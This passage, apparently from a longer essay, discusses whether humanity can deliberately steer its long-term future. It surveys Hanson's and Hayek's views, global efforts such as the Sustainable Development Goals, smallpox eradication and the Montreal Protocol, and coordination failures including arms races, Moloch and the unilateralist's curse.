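The economist Robin Hanson is nearly as doubtful about control, but he draws practical advice from his doubts. In 2014 he entered an essay competition on how humanity should steer the future, and published the opening on his blog as *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*. He asks readers to imagine floating down a wide, fast river at night, clinging to a log, with rough water ahead. Thinking about which river they would prefer would be pointless. They should look for the rocks, work out which places they could reach, and save their strength for getting there.

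Hanson's reasons are that people coordinate badly, especially over large distances and long periods. There is no world government, and organisations rarely plan more than ten years ahead. He therefore thinks the first priority is to forecast what will happen if we do nothing to influence the future, because once we can see a danger ahead, it is easy to decide how to avoid it.

That last step is too easy because governments, unlike a single swimmer trying to avoid rocks, may see the same danger but disagree about who should act. The forecasts are still valuable, particularly because a limited effort is likely to achieve more if it starts early and in the right place.

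Hanson also claims that today's world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. A reader who commented on his full essay, *Look Hard Then Steer Slightly*, suggested imagining the twentieth century rerun many times from 1900. The reader asked whether the year 2000 would always have about six billion people, cheap computers and almost no use of nuclear weapons in war, or whether it could have turned out very differently if powerful people had acted differently.

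We can't rerun history with one event changed, and even if we could, the results would be easy to misread. In June 1914 the driver of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to the man who then shot him. If he had driven straight on, the century might have gone quite differently. That would show that history depends on accidents, but not that anyone could have steered it, since nobody at the time could have known what depended on that turn. To show that history is steerable, we would need cases in which people foresaw a result, acted to bring it about and got roughly what they intended.

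### The choice transition

*On the emergence of history's reins* starts from a similar view of the present but is more open about the future. It asks which forces best explain what was happening in the world at different times. Ten billion years ago the best explanations would have come from physics, ten million years ago from biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago largely from culture. Each force gave rise to the next without foresight. Humans can look ahead, but so far they do this well only on small and medium scales, such as when constructing a building or vaccinating a population. The essay sorts the other forces that shape the world today into three rough groups.

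The first group consists of things that people chose but now find hard to change, including legal systems, political institutions and corporations. A constitution may still determine how a country makes decisions long after the circumstances it was written for have disappeared. The second group emerges from large numbers of people dealing with one another, and includes markets, arms races and the spread of ideas. Ideas can succeed because they are easy to pass on, not because anyone has judged them good. (Hanson has more recently come to worry about this, calling it cultural drift.) The third group is natural: people have to eat, other planets are hard to reach, and some technologies are much easier to invent than others.

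These groups call for different remedies. People can try to repeal a law they dislike, but nobody can repeal an arms race, and a country may be unable to leave one on its own. The groups also overlap. For example, parliaments created the legal form of the corporation, but competition strongly influences what corporations do with it.

A choice transition would be a lasting change after which deliberate steering determined which major forces arose and how much influence they had. The essay gives three conditions for it, which some sufficiently powerful agent or coalition would have to meet:

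- It must be farsighted enough to understand and shape new forces as they emerge.
- It must care significantly about long-term consequences.
- Its members must be able to coordinate to do what they think would be good.

Having one or two of these is not enough. Climate scientists have had considerable foresight, and many of them care about the distant future, but they cannot make countries act together. A wartime alliance can coordinate well without planning for anything beyond victory. Even a coalition whose members all care about the future may fail to keep to a plan if some are more patient than others.

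The transition would not require a single ruler. Many groups with different aims could go through it together if they could see harmful new dynamics coming and agree to prevent them. These groups would not be all-powerful, and new forces could still arise, but people would understand and accept those forces before they had much influence. The essay predicts that the change, if it happens, will be permanent, because whoever was steering could prevent rivals from taking over. It could therefore turn out very well or very badly.

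They think some such transition is very likely eventually, partly because artificial intelligence could improve foresight and coordination. They call this a best guess and admit that the world might grow more complex faster than anyone's understanding of it improves. Better prediction tools also give everyone else new things to do, which the people steering must then predict.

### How much room for choice?

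Haff allows for the least human choice, and Hanson for only slightly more. Hayek thought people could choose the rules of a large society but not its detailed results. Niklas Luhmann similarly thought governments could disturb an economy but not direct it. *On the emergence of history's reins* argues that people have little choice about the long-run future now but could have a great deal later.

A tax on carbon dioxide shows how these views differ in practice. Hayek could have accepted it as a general rule where prices fail, but would have objected if officials then decided which factories should use which fuel. Haff has argued that policies are likely to fail if they consider only human well-being and ignore technology's need for energy, so he would expect the tax to work only where another source of energy was ready. Hanson would first ask what emissions would be without the tax. If solar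 power were about to replace coal anyway, the effort might do more good in an industry such as steel. Someone who wanted a choice transition would also have to ask what forces the tax might set off, such as factories moving to countries without one, and whether later generations could still change it.

The deepest disagreement is about foresight. Haff says that the technosphere is unpredictable wherever its behaviour depends on future knowledge, and Hayek valued freedom largely because nobody can tell in advance who will discover what. Steering would be hopeless if it required us to predict discoveries, because anyone who could fully describe a discovery would already have made it.

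But steering may require only that people notice a new force while it is still small and respond before it becomes hard to change. In that case, a lot depends on how fast the force spreads and how fast people can respond. Farming took thousands of years to spread around the world, whereas Facebook had a billion users within nine years. A civilisation that needed ten years to agree on a response would have had plenty of time to deal with farming, but would have been too late for Facebook.

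## Has humanity ever agreed on aims and acted on them?

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. It has killed nobody since 1978 because governments decided to eradicate it and succeeded. Anyone who argues that humanity can steer its civilisation needs cases like this as evidence. But governments have also made many solemn declarations that changed very little, and it takes some care to work out which kind of case is typical.

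### Do people want the same things?

It would be easier to agree on a programme for the whole world if people's values were becoming more alike. The best evidence on whether they are comes from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of adults since 1981. By 2022, it had collected answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. Forty questions about values appear in all seven rounds.

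To see whether countries are converging, one can put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1, average them within each country, and measure the spread of the averages. Suppose three countries once averaged 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on whether divorce is justifiable, and now average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They have diverged because the spread has doubled, even though no country has become less tolerant.

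On this measure, countries moved apart on 27 of the forty questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Between the first and latest interviews in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Most of the divergence is a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries have become more alike.

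The survey's early rounds covered few countries, so the addition of others later might have caused some of this divergence. But values also moved apart among 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. Most of that change happened between the 1990s and the 2000s, and the divergence seems to have slowed since.

These differences still leave room for common projects. The seven questions on which countries diverged most are about homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. People can disagree about all of these and still want clean water, just as Friedrich Hayek's paper merchant can supply both the church and the atheists. But wanting the same thing is not enough. In laboratory games, groups often lose money that every member wanted to save because too few members pay towards saving it.

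### The Sustainable Development Goals

The seventeen Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2015, are the closest thing humanity has to a written programme. They have 169 targets, mostly for 2030, on subjects ranging from extreme poverty to the oceans. The drafting group had thirty seats, but more than seventy countries wanted one, so they shared seats in twos and threes. The goals are not legally binding, and reviews of governments' performance are voluntary because many governments resisted strict ones. In Renate Mayntz's terms, the programme has many goals but very few instruments for achieving them.

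Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit (2022), in *Global Governance*, asked whether organisations had changed their behaviour because of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Their chapter is part of an assessment for which 61 scholars examined more than 3,000 studies, looking for changes in what people said, in laws and policies, and in institutions. They found that talk had changed a good deal. Officials and companies often refer to the goals, and 176 countries had presented reviews of their own progress. But new laws were rare, and the scholars found little evidence that governments had moved substantial amounts of money. Governments tended to select the goals that suited their existing policies. Paraguay adopted its 2030 development plan a year before the goals existed, and never merged the two.

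The studies end in April 2021, and budgets can take longer than six years to change. Biermann and colleagues also note that there was little relevant research on global institutions. One important budget has since shrunk. Official development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, according to the United Nations' *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026). Most governments still support the goals, but the United States now opposes them.

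The results so far are mixed. The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) covers 139 targets with enough data to show a trend. Of these, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly, and 15% are worse than in 2015.

The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a research network that works with the United Nations, gives a much lower figure of 16%. This is mainly because SDSN's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) counts only targets that the world is likely to meet by the deadline. If the target is to halve a death rate by 2030 and the rate is on course to fall by a third, the United Nations might count this as moderate progress, but SDSN counts it as a miss. SDSN also selects its own indicators, so the two figures would probably differ a little even if both bodies counted the same way.

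Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals does not prove that "purposeful global action transforms lives at scale", although the United Nations writes that it does. The share of people with internet access rose from 40% to 74% after 2015, but phone companies were already extending their networks to win customers. To credit the goals, we would need some idea of what would have happened without them, for example by checking whether the trends sped up after 2015. Biermann and colleagues found that many of the changes in global institutions continued reforms that had begun earlier.

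Even where deliberate action clearly helped, the goals may not have been the reason for it. New HIV infections fell by 30% between 2015 and 2024, and treatment contributed a lot to that fall. But the biggest international programmes paying for treatment in poor countries started in the early 2000s, so they were working towards this aim before the goals were set. It is also hard to judge the goals by the targets that have slipped, since wars and the pandemic might have done even more damage without the goals.

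### Do treaties work?

Treaties are legally binding, but their record is mixed. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises their team's 2022 review, the first to bring together the measured effects of treaties in every field. The team found 224 quantitative studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

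The team also compared four ways of holding governments to their promises. Complaints procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, looked as if it might help. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out the plan for this comparison in advance, so the researchers did not just search the data for a pattern.

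But the finding rests on very little evidence. Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement mechanism, according to *More harm than good*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*. Both were environmental treaties, and they may have done better than the others for many reasons besides enforcement.

Pooling such different studies also causes problems. To compare tariffs with child labour, the team converted every result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A treaty that cut pollution by 2% with a standard error of 0.5 would score 4, while one that cut it by 30% with a standard error of 15 would score only 2, although the second may have done far more good. This method favours fields with plenty of data, such as trade, which countries record in great detail.

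The effects of treaties are also hard to measure because governments choose which ones to join. One study of the Convention Against Torture found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that signatories were more likely to. The researchers suggest that authoritarian governments may sign for a quick political advantage. If so, a bad record among signatories may reflect which governments signed rather than the treaty's effect. Selection can also make a treaty look more effective than it is, because countries that already expect to trade more have a good reason to join a trade agreement.

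A treaty can also recommend effective policies yet make no difference itself. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* draws this distinction for smoking. Many tobacco policies are effective, but countries can adopt them without a treaty, so their success does not show that a treaty was needed.

Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may seem ineffective only because nobody has studied them rigorously. This is a particular problem for treaties that every country has joined, because no outsiders are left for comparison. The review is good evidence that signing a treaty is usually not enough, but an average cannot show that no treaty has ever worked.

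### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Organization's assembly that its members eradicate smallpox worldwide. The assembly agreed the following year, but for some time it provided hardly any money or staff, partly because the organisation was spending heavily on malaria. Although the Soviet Union donated vaccine and several countries ran mass vaccinations, in 1966 the disease was still established in about thirty countries and infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. At that stage, the programme looked rather like the Sustainable Development Goals do now.

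That year the assembly voted, by a margin of two, to spend $2.4 million a year on a more intensive effort. Donald Henderson, an American doctor, took charge in 1967, aiming to finish within ten years. His staff had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat, and soon they also had a forked needle that needed only about a quarter as much vaccine as earlier methods. A villager could learn to use the needle in minutes.

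The first plan relied mainly on vaccinating at least 80% of the population in every affected country. William Foege, another American doctor, found a better method in December 1966, when he did not have enough vaccine for everyone during an outbreak in eastern Nigeria. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, and his team vaccinated the people around each case. The outbreak ended, although many people in the region still had no protection. The method worked because smallpox spread fairly slowly, mostly through close contact with people who already had a visible rash, and because the vaccine could protect someone who had caught the virus a few days earlier.

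Smallpox was hardest to eradicate in India. From 1973 health workers searched the country house by house, and at the programme's height a single search could involve over 100,000 workers and some 100 million homes. They offered rewards to anyone who reported a case. The early searches found far more smallpox than officials had admitted, which made the programme look worse just as it was starting to work. Some teams vaccinated people by force. India had its last case in 1975. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. A laboratory accident in Birmingham caused one more death in 1978. After independent experts had confirmed, country by country, that the disease was gone, the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980.

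The intensive programme cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international donors. Rich countries could then stop vaccinating their own children, which saved them far more than they had given.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox in the middle of the Cold War, so a common project evidently does not require common values. But their agreement was more limited than it appeared. According to Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme before he emigrated, the Soviet Union later produced smallpox by the ton as a weapon. The end of vaccination had made the world more vulnerable to such an attack.

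### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. They warned that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within a few years. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

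In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and members could tighten the limits as the science improved. Members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Nick Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code similarly puts outsiders at a disadvantage.

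In 1990 rich countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs under the Montreal Protocol, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. Its members agreed to end CFC use completely, and later brought the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

Industry made it easier for governments to limit CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986. It had good prospects of selling substitutes, and it preferred international limits to an American law because they would also bind its foreign competitors. It is hard to say whether governments would have succeeded against a united industry.

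The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains that manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which also damage ozone, and then with HFCs, which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the members met in Kigali and agreed to cut HFCs as well, which could avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all members have met their first targets.

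The members have also caught cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the gas to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

The ozone hole changes a lot with the weather, so a single year is little evidence of whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole together with NASA, attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research,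 estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still as abundant as they were in 2000.

The concentration of those chemicals is a steadier guide to recovery. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that in the Antarctic stratosphere it has fallen about a third of the way from its peak to its level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

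The ozone layer could still take longer to recover. The treaty largely exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials for other products, and more of the gas escapes than experts had expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. Nobody would have noticed the illegal CFC-11 without monitoring, but the monitoring network is shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

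### A weapon that armies gave up

People have sometimes agreed not to develop a technology. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers knew how to build lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from far away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought together experts on lasers, eye injuries and the law of war.

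For years, several military powers saw no need to ban blinding lasers. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one for sale, and the American army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. The United States changed its position that September and cancelled the weapon in October. That month, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. More than a hundred countries have since joined, and blinding lasers have not become a normal part of war.

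The ban on blinding lasers is only modest evidence that humanity can reject a technology. Armies already had many other ways to disable soldiers, so they gave up little. The ban still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and lasers used for other purposes that blind someone by accident. Blinding lasers might also have remained rare without a ban. But the timing suggests that the negotiations mattered, because at least two countries had working weapons and one of them dropped its project just as countries were agreeing on the ban.

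### Learning from successes

In all three cases, governments pursued a narrow aim and did not have to settle their other quarrels first. They also found measures that worked in very different circumstances, such as the smallpox vaccine, which protected both farmers in Bihar and nomads in Somalia. The powers that could have blocked each effort had something to gain from it, or little to lose. For smallpox and ozone, rich countries also paid some of the poorer ones' costs, and the people in charge kept measuring the results and changed their methods when they had to.

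Carbon dioxide is a harder problem in almost all these respects. It comes from power stations, cars, farms and cement works, and some of the countries with the most influence over an agreement earn much of their income from oil and gas.

The features of three successes don't show what makes global efforts succeed, though, because failures may have had the same features. Suppose that 100 global efforts include 10 successes, and that 9 of the successes and 81 of the 90 failures had good monitoring. Monitoring made no difference in this case, because efforts succeeded 10% of the time with or without it, but someone who studied only the successes could think it was the cause.

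Other campaigns resembled the successful ones but did not reach their goals. The World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, with a clear aim and much more money than the smallpox campaign ever received. It gave up the goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides and donors had lost patience. The campaign against polio started in 1988 and was supposed to finish by 2000, but the virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan 25 years after that deadline. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so health workers cannot find every case by looking for sick people, as they could with smallpox.

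Restraint has also failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. But the ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, so their absence cannot fully explain the failure. Perhaps Soviet leaders valued biological weapons more than any army valued blinding lasers.

A fairer test would list global efforts when they begin, record their features at that point, and wait to see which succeed. Anyone judging smallpox eradication in 1966, after seven years of neglect and a vote won by a margin of two, would probably have expected it to fail.

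## How can conflicting aims end in catastrophe?

If the smallpox campaign had failed, people would have kept dying of smallpox, as they had for centuries, and someone could have tried again later. Most failures to cooperate are of this kind, wasting money, time or lives without threatening civilisation. But similar conflicts can also do irreparable damage. Which result is more likely depends largely on how fast the harm grows and whether people could reverse it.

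### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case of waste in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so everyone chooses it and the trip takes everyone an hour.

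If half the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, which is the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 60 divided by 45, or 4/3.

A larger network need not be any worse. In *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2007) proves that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any road network, however large or complicated, if the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. Even the paradox that Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 stays within this limit. In his example, drivers have two routes, each with one narrow road and one wide road, and everyone needs 90 minutes. Then someone builds a very fast link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. All the drivers take it, and everyone now needs two hours.

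The limit disappears when delays rise more steeply. Suppose the journey time on the narrow road in Pigou's example, in hours, is the share of drivers using it raised to the power of 100, so the road stays clear until it is almost full. With 95% of drivers on it, the journey takes 21 seconds. Sending the other 5% along the wide road would bring the average across all drivers down to just over three minutes. But drivers who choose for themselves all take the narrow road and need an hour, about 18 times as long. With even steeper curves, the ratio can be as large as you like.

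How much harm a lack of coordination does depends less on how large civilisation is than on whether the systems people share get worse gradually or seem fine until they are close to a limit. We therefore can't infer from size alone that the harm must be great.

### Losses that last

Some losses from conflicting aims are permanent, unlike a traffic jam, which clears overnight. Suppose the boats on a lake can catch 100 tonnes of fish a year forever if they limit themselves. If they compete, they catch 200 tonnes in the first year and wipe out the fish. By limiting themselves, they would have caught five times as much after ten years and fifty times as much after a century, and the ratio would keep growing for as long as people wanted to fish there.

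Impatience limits how bad this looks. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the endless supply of fish is worth only ten times as much as the first year's overfishing. There is no such limit for anyone who thinks later generations matter as much as our own.

A shared resource can also become almost worthless without disappearing. *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource* (2022) gives the example of farmers pumping water from the same underground reservoir. As the water level falls, they all need deeper and more powerful wells. Each farmer considers their own costs but not those their pumping adds for everyone else.

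In a simple version of this model, the farmers are identical, and the return on each unit of pumping falls in a straight line as total pumping rises. The table shows the share of the maximum joint profit they make if each decides separately.

| Number of farmers | Share of the best joint profit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 4% |

In this model, unlike in Roughgarden's road networks, the number of actors matters a great deal. Without a common plan, a hundred farmers each get about a twenty-fifth of the profit they would get with one. This is waste on a very large scale rather than catastrophe, because the model's reservoir recovers as soon as people pump less, but some real reservoirs would take centuries to refill.

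By design, the model leaves out attempts to prevent the problem, but people often do prevent it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many arrangements like this that had lasted for centuries. They worked partly because neighbours could count each other's cows, which is easier than measuring another country's emissions.

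### Arms races

An arms race can end in waste or disaster, depending on what happens after both sides have armed. The following table, adapted from an example in the lecture slides *Price of Anarchy* (2014), shows each country's costs, so lower numbers are better. The cost to each country if both arm is *d*.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: *d* + 1, B: 0 |
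| **A arms** | A: 0, B: *d* + 1 | A: *d*, B: *d* |

In the earlier arms race example, arming always saves a country one unit, so both countries arm. Their total cost is then 2*d*, compared with 2 if neither had armed, so the price of anarchy is *d*. If *d* is 3, they have wasted some money. If *d* includes a war that destroys both countries, it might be in the thousands. But arming saves each country the same one unit in both cases, so a worse joint outcome does not by itself give either government a reason to stop.

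An arms race may also create a small risk that lasts for a long time. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year would mean about a 40% chance over fifty years, though nobody knows the true figure. The superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986. Bostrom reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that scholars still disagree about how much luck it took to survive the Cold War.

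Bostrom's account suggests that the type of weapon mattered as well as the rivalry. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could strike back after a surprise attack because enough of their weapons, especially those on submarines, could survive it. Neither could therefore expect to win by attacking first. He asks us to imagine that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each government would then have known that whoever struck first might escape almost unharmed, and that its rival knew this too. Either might have attacked only because it feared the other would attack first.

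Rivals can also get out of an arms race. The world now has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, far fewer than in 1986, partly because Washington and Moscow negotiated limits and let each other's inspectors in. The table describes a single choice, but governments deal with each other repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's earlier choices. This makes restraint possible, although the remaining warheads are still enough for a catastrophe.

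### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2014) argues that arms races, overfishing and many other social problems have the same structure, which he calls a multipolar trap. People are competing for something, and one of them gains an advantage by sacrificing some other value. The others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Once everyone has done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. Alexander names this process after Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed children.

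One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each could make $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together they make nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If all of them use one, each makes $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so there is always a risk that farmers will break an agreement to use filters.

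Alexander fears that enough competition would eventually remove everything that does not help anyone win, including art, leisure and perhaps happiness. A small disadvantage can become decisive as it compounds. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one gives its staff longer holidays, which makes it shrink by 5% relative to its rival in each round of competition. After 10 rounds it is 60% of its rival's size, and after 100 rounds it is 0.6%.

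This only works if the holidays really are a disadvantage, the rival invests the savings in growth, and the competition goes on for a long time. Real competition has often left people much more slack. A full-time worker in Germany worked more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870, and the average German worker now works fewer than 1,400, even though German firms have faced plenty of competition during that time. Rising productivity let people choose more free time, and laws and union agreements limited working hours for many competing firms at once, so no single firm had to fall behind by offering shorter hours.

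Alexander acknowledges that spare resources, physical limits such as the need for sleep, the need to satisfy customers, and coordination have held Moloch back. He worries that technology will weaken some of these protections. The history of working hours cannot rule that out, because 150 years may be too short to show where competition leads. But it does show that his conclusion is a prediction about the very long run under particular conditions, not a description of how competition normally works.

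He also doubts that a well-ordered society could protect itself by closing its borders, since less scrupulous foreigners would probably outcompete it. He therefore hopes for a "Gardener", a power devoted to human values and strong enough to keep competition within limits, though such a power would bring its own dangers.

### A race to the stars

Alexander's argument might apply better in space, where a competition could last a very long time with no government over it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes colonists who travel from star to star. At each star they build a colony, which sends out new ships, or "seeds". Nobody can enforce property rights over stars that no one has reached yet.

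Some colonists might stay at a star for a long time and enjoy its resources before sending out ships, while others might use everything they can to send ships quickly. After many generations, nearly everyone at the front will be descended from colonists whose strategy gave the highest sustainable average speed. Hanson can therefore predict how the people at the front will behave without knowing what the first colonists wanted. Even if only one group in a million cared about nothing but speed, its descendants would eventually lead the expansion.

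Hanson discussed the idea on a mailing list with Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who suggested that the pressure would apply only at the borders and that regions behind them might remain almost untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last very long, but said someone would need to model it to be sure.

The number of generations is also crucial. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, so selection acts over many generations. If ships could cross enormous distances in one go, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

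Physics would also reduce the reward for burning more resources to travel faster on a long journey. A ship travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about three and a half times as much energy as one travelling at 99%, but arrives only nine years earlier on a journey of a thousand light years. Those nine years could still decide who gets a particular star, but a slightly slower civilisation could get nearly as many stars if it expanded in a different direction. People who wanted happy lives for their descendants could also expand as fast as everyone else and enjoy any remaining resources later.

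Our descendants could lose most of what they could ever use, but the only evidence for this is a model that assumes the colonists never coordinate. Hanson (2008) himself says the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group can do serious harm even if all its members have the same aim. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. They all want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the plan would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

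Suppose the plan is harmful, and each country independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. With ten countries, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases the particles is about 40%. That chance rises to 64% with twenty countries and over 99% with a hundred, even though each country is no more likely to make the mistake.

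Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The figures depend on the mistakes being independent. If all twenty countries relied on the same climate model, they would usually be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone acted would be closer to 5%. The chance also depends on how harmful the project is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, people's estimates of a project's value vary randomly around the truth. If the project is harmful by about the size of a typical error, there is about a 50% chance that at least one person in a group of four will go ahead. If it is three times as harmful, the chance is below 3% even in a group of twenty, because hardly anyone would mistake it for a good idea.

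The curse therefore leads mainly to mildly harmful projects, and to disasters that are hard to foresee. The Australian landowner Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways of doing so, all of which have drawbacks.

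- **Share information.** People who know what the others know may come to agree. But they may also still disagree, and if the project is to publish something dangerous, such as how to make a virus, explaining it to everyone could cause the very harm they are trying to prevent.
- **Be more cautious.** People can ask what the project would be worth if everyone else was more pessimistic than they are, and act only if it still seems good enough. They need to know roughly how many others could act, and some good projects will not happen.
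- **Defer to the group.** People can follow the law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. With five actors who each have a 5% chance of error, a majority would wrongly approve the project only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 23% if they all decide separately. But national laws don't help much when the most permissive country can go ahead, and a vote among those able to act leaves out countries that chose not to develop the technology because they thought it was dangerous.

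Deferring to the group has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. They kept to this until the next year, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.

Requiring everyone to agree would be a poor solution, because it creates the opposite problem, where a single mistaken country can block a good treaty. If twenty countries each had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the treaty, it would fail 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be mistakes of this kind, although others clearly reflect national interests.

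They worry most that their own principle would have stopped many people who turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and that people mention the curse mainly when they want to stop someone from doing something.

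Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have helped by offsetting this. Both replies are plausible, but we can't tell from either whether people are now too cautious or not cautious enough. It seems sensible to be more cautious where the possible damage is greater. Society can survive many bad books for the sake of a few important ones, but it could not accept the same trade-off with engineered diseases.

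### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) extends this concern to technology as a whole. He compares invention to taking balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back, because we cannot un-invent things.

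Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. The physicists who discovered nuclear chain reactions did not choose to make bombs difficult to build, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they are.

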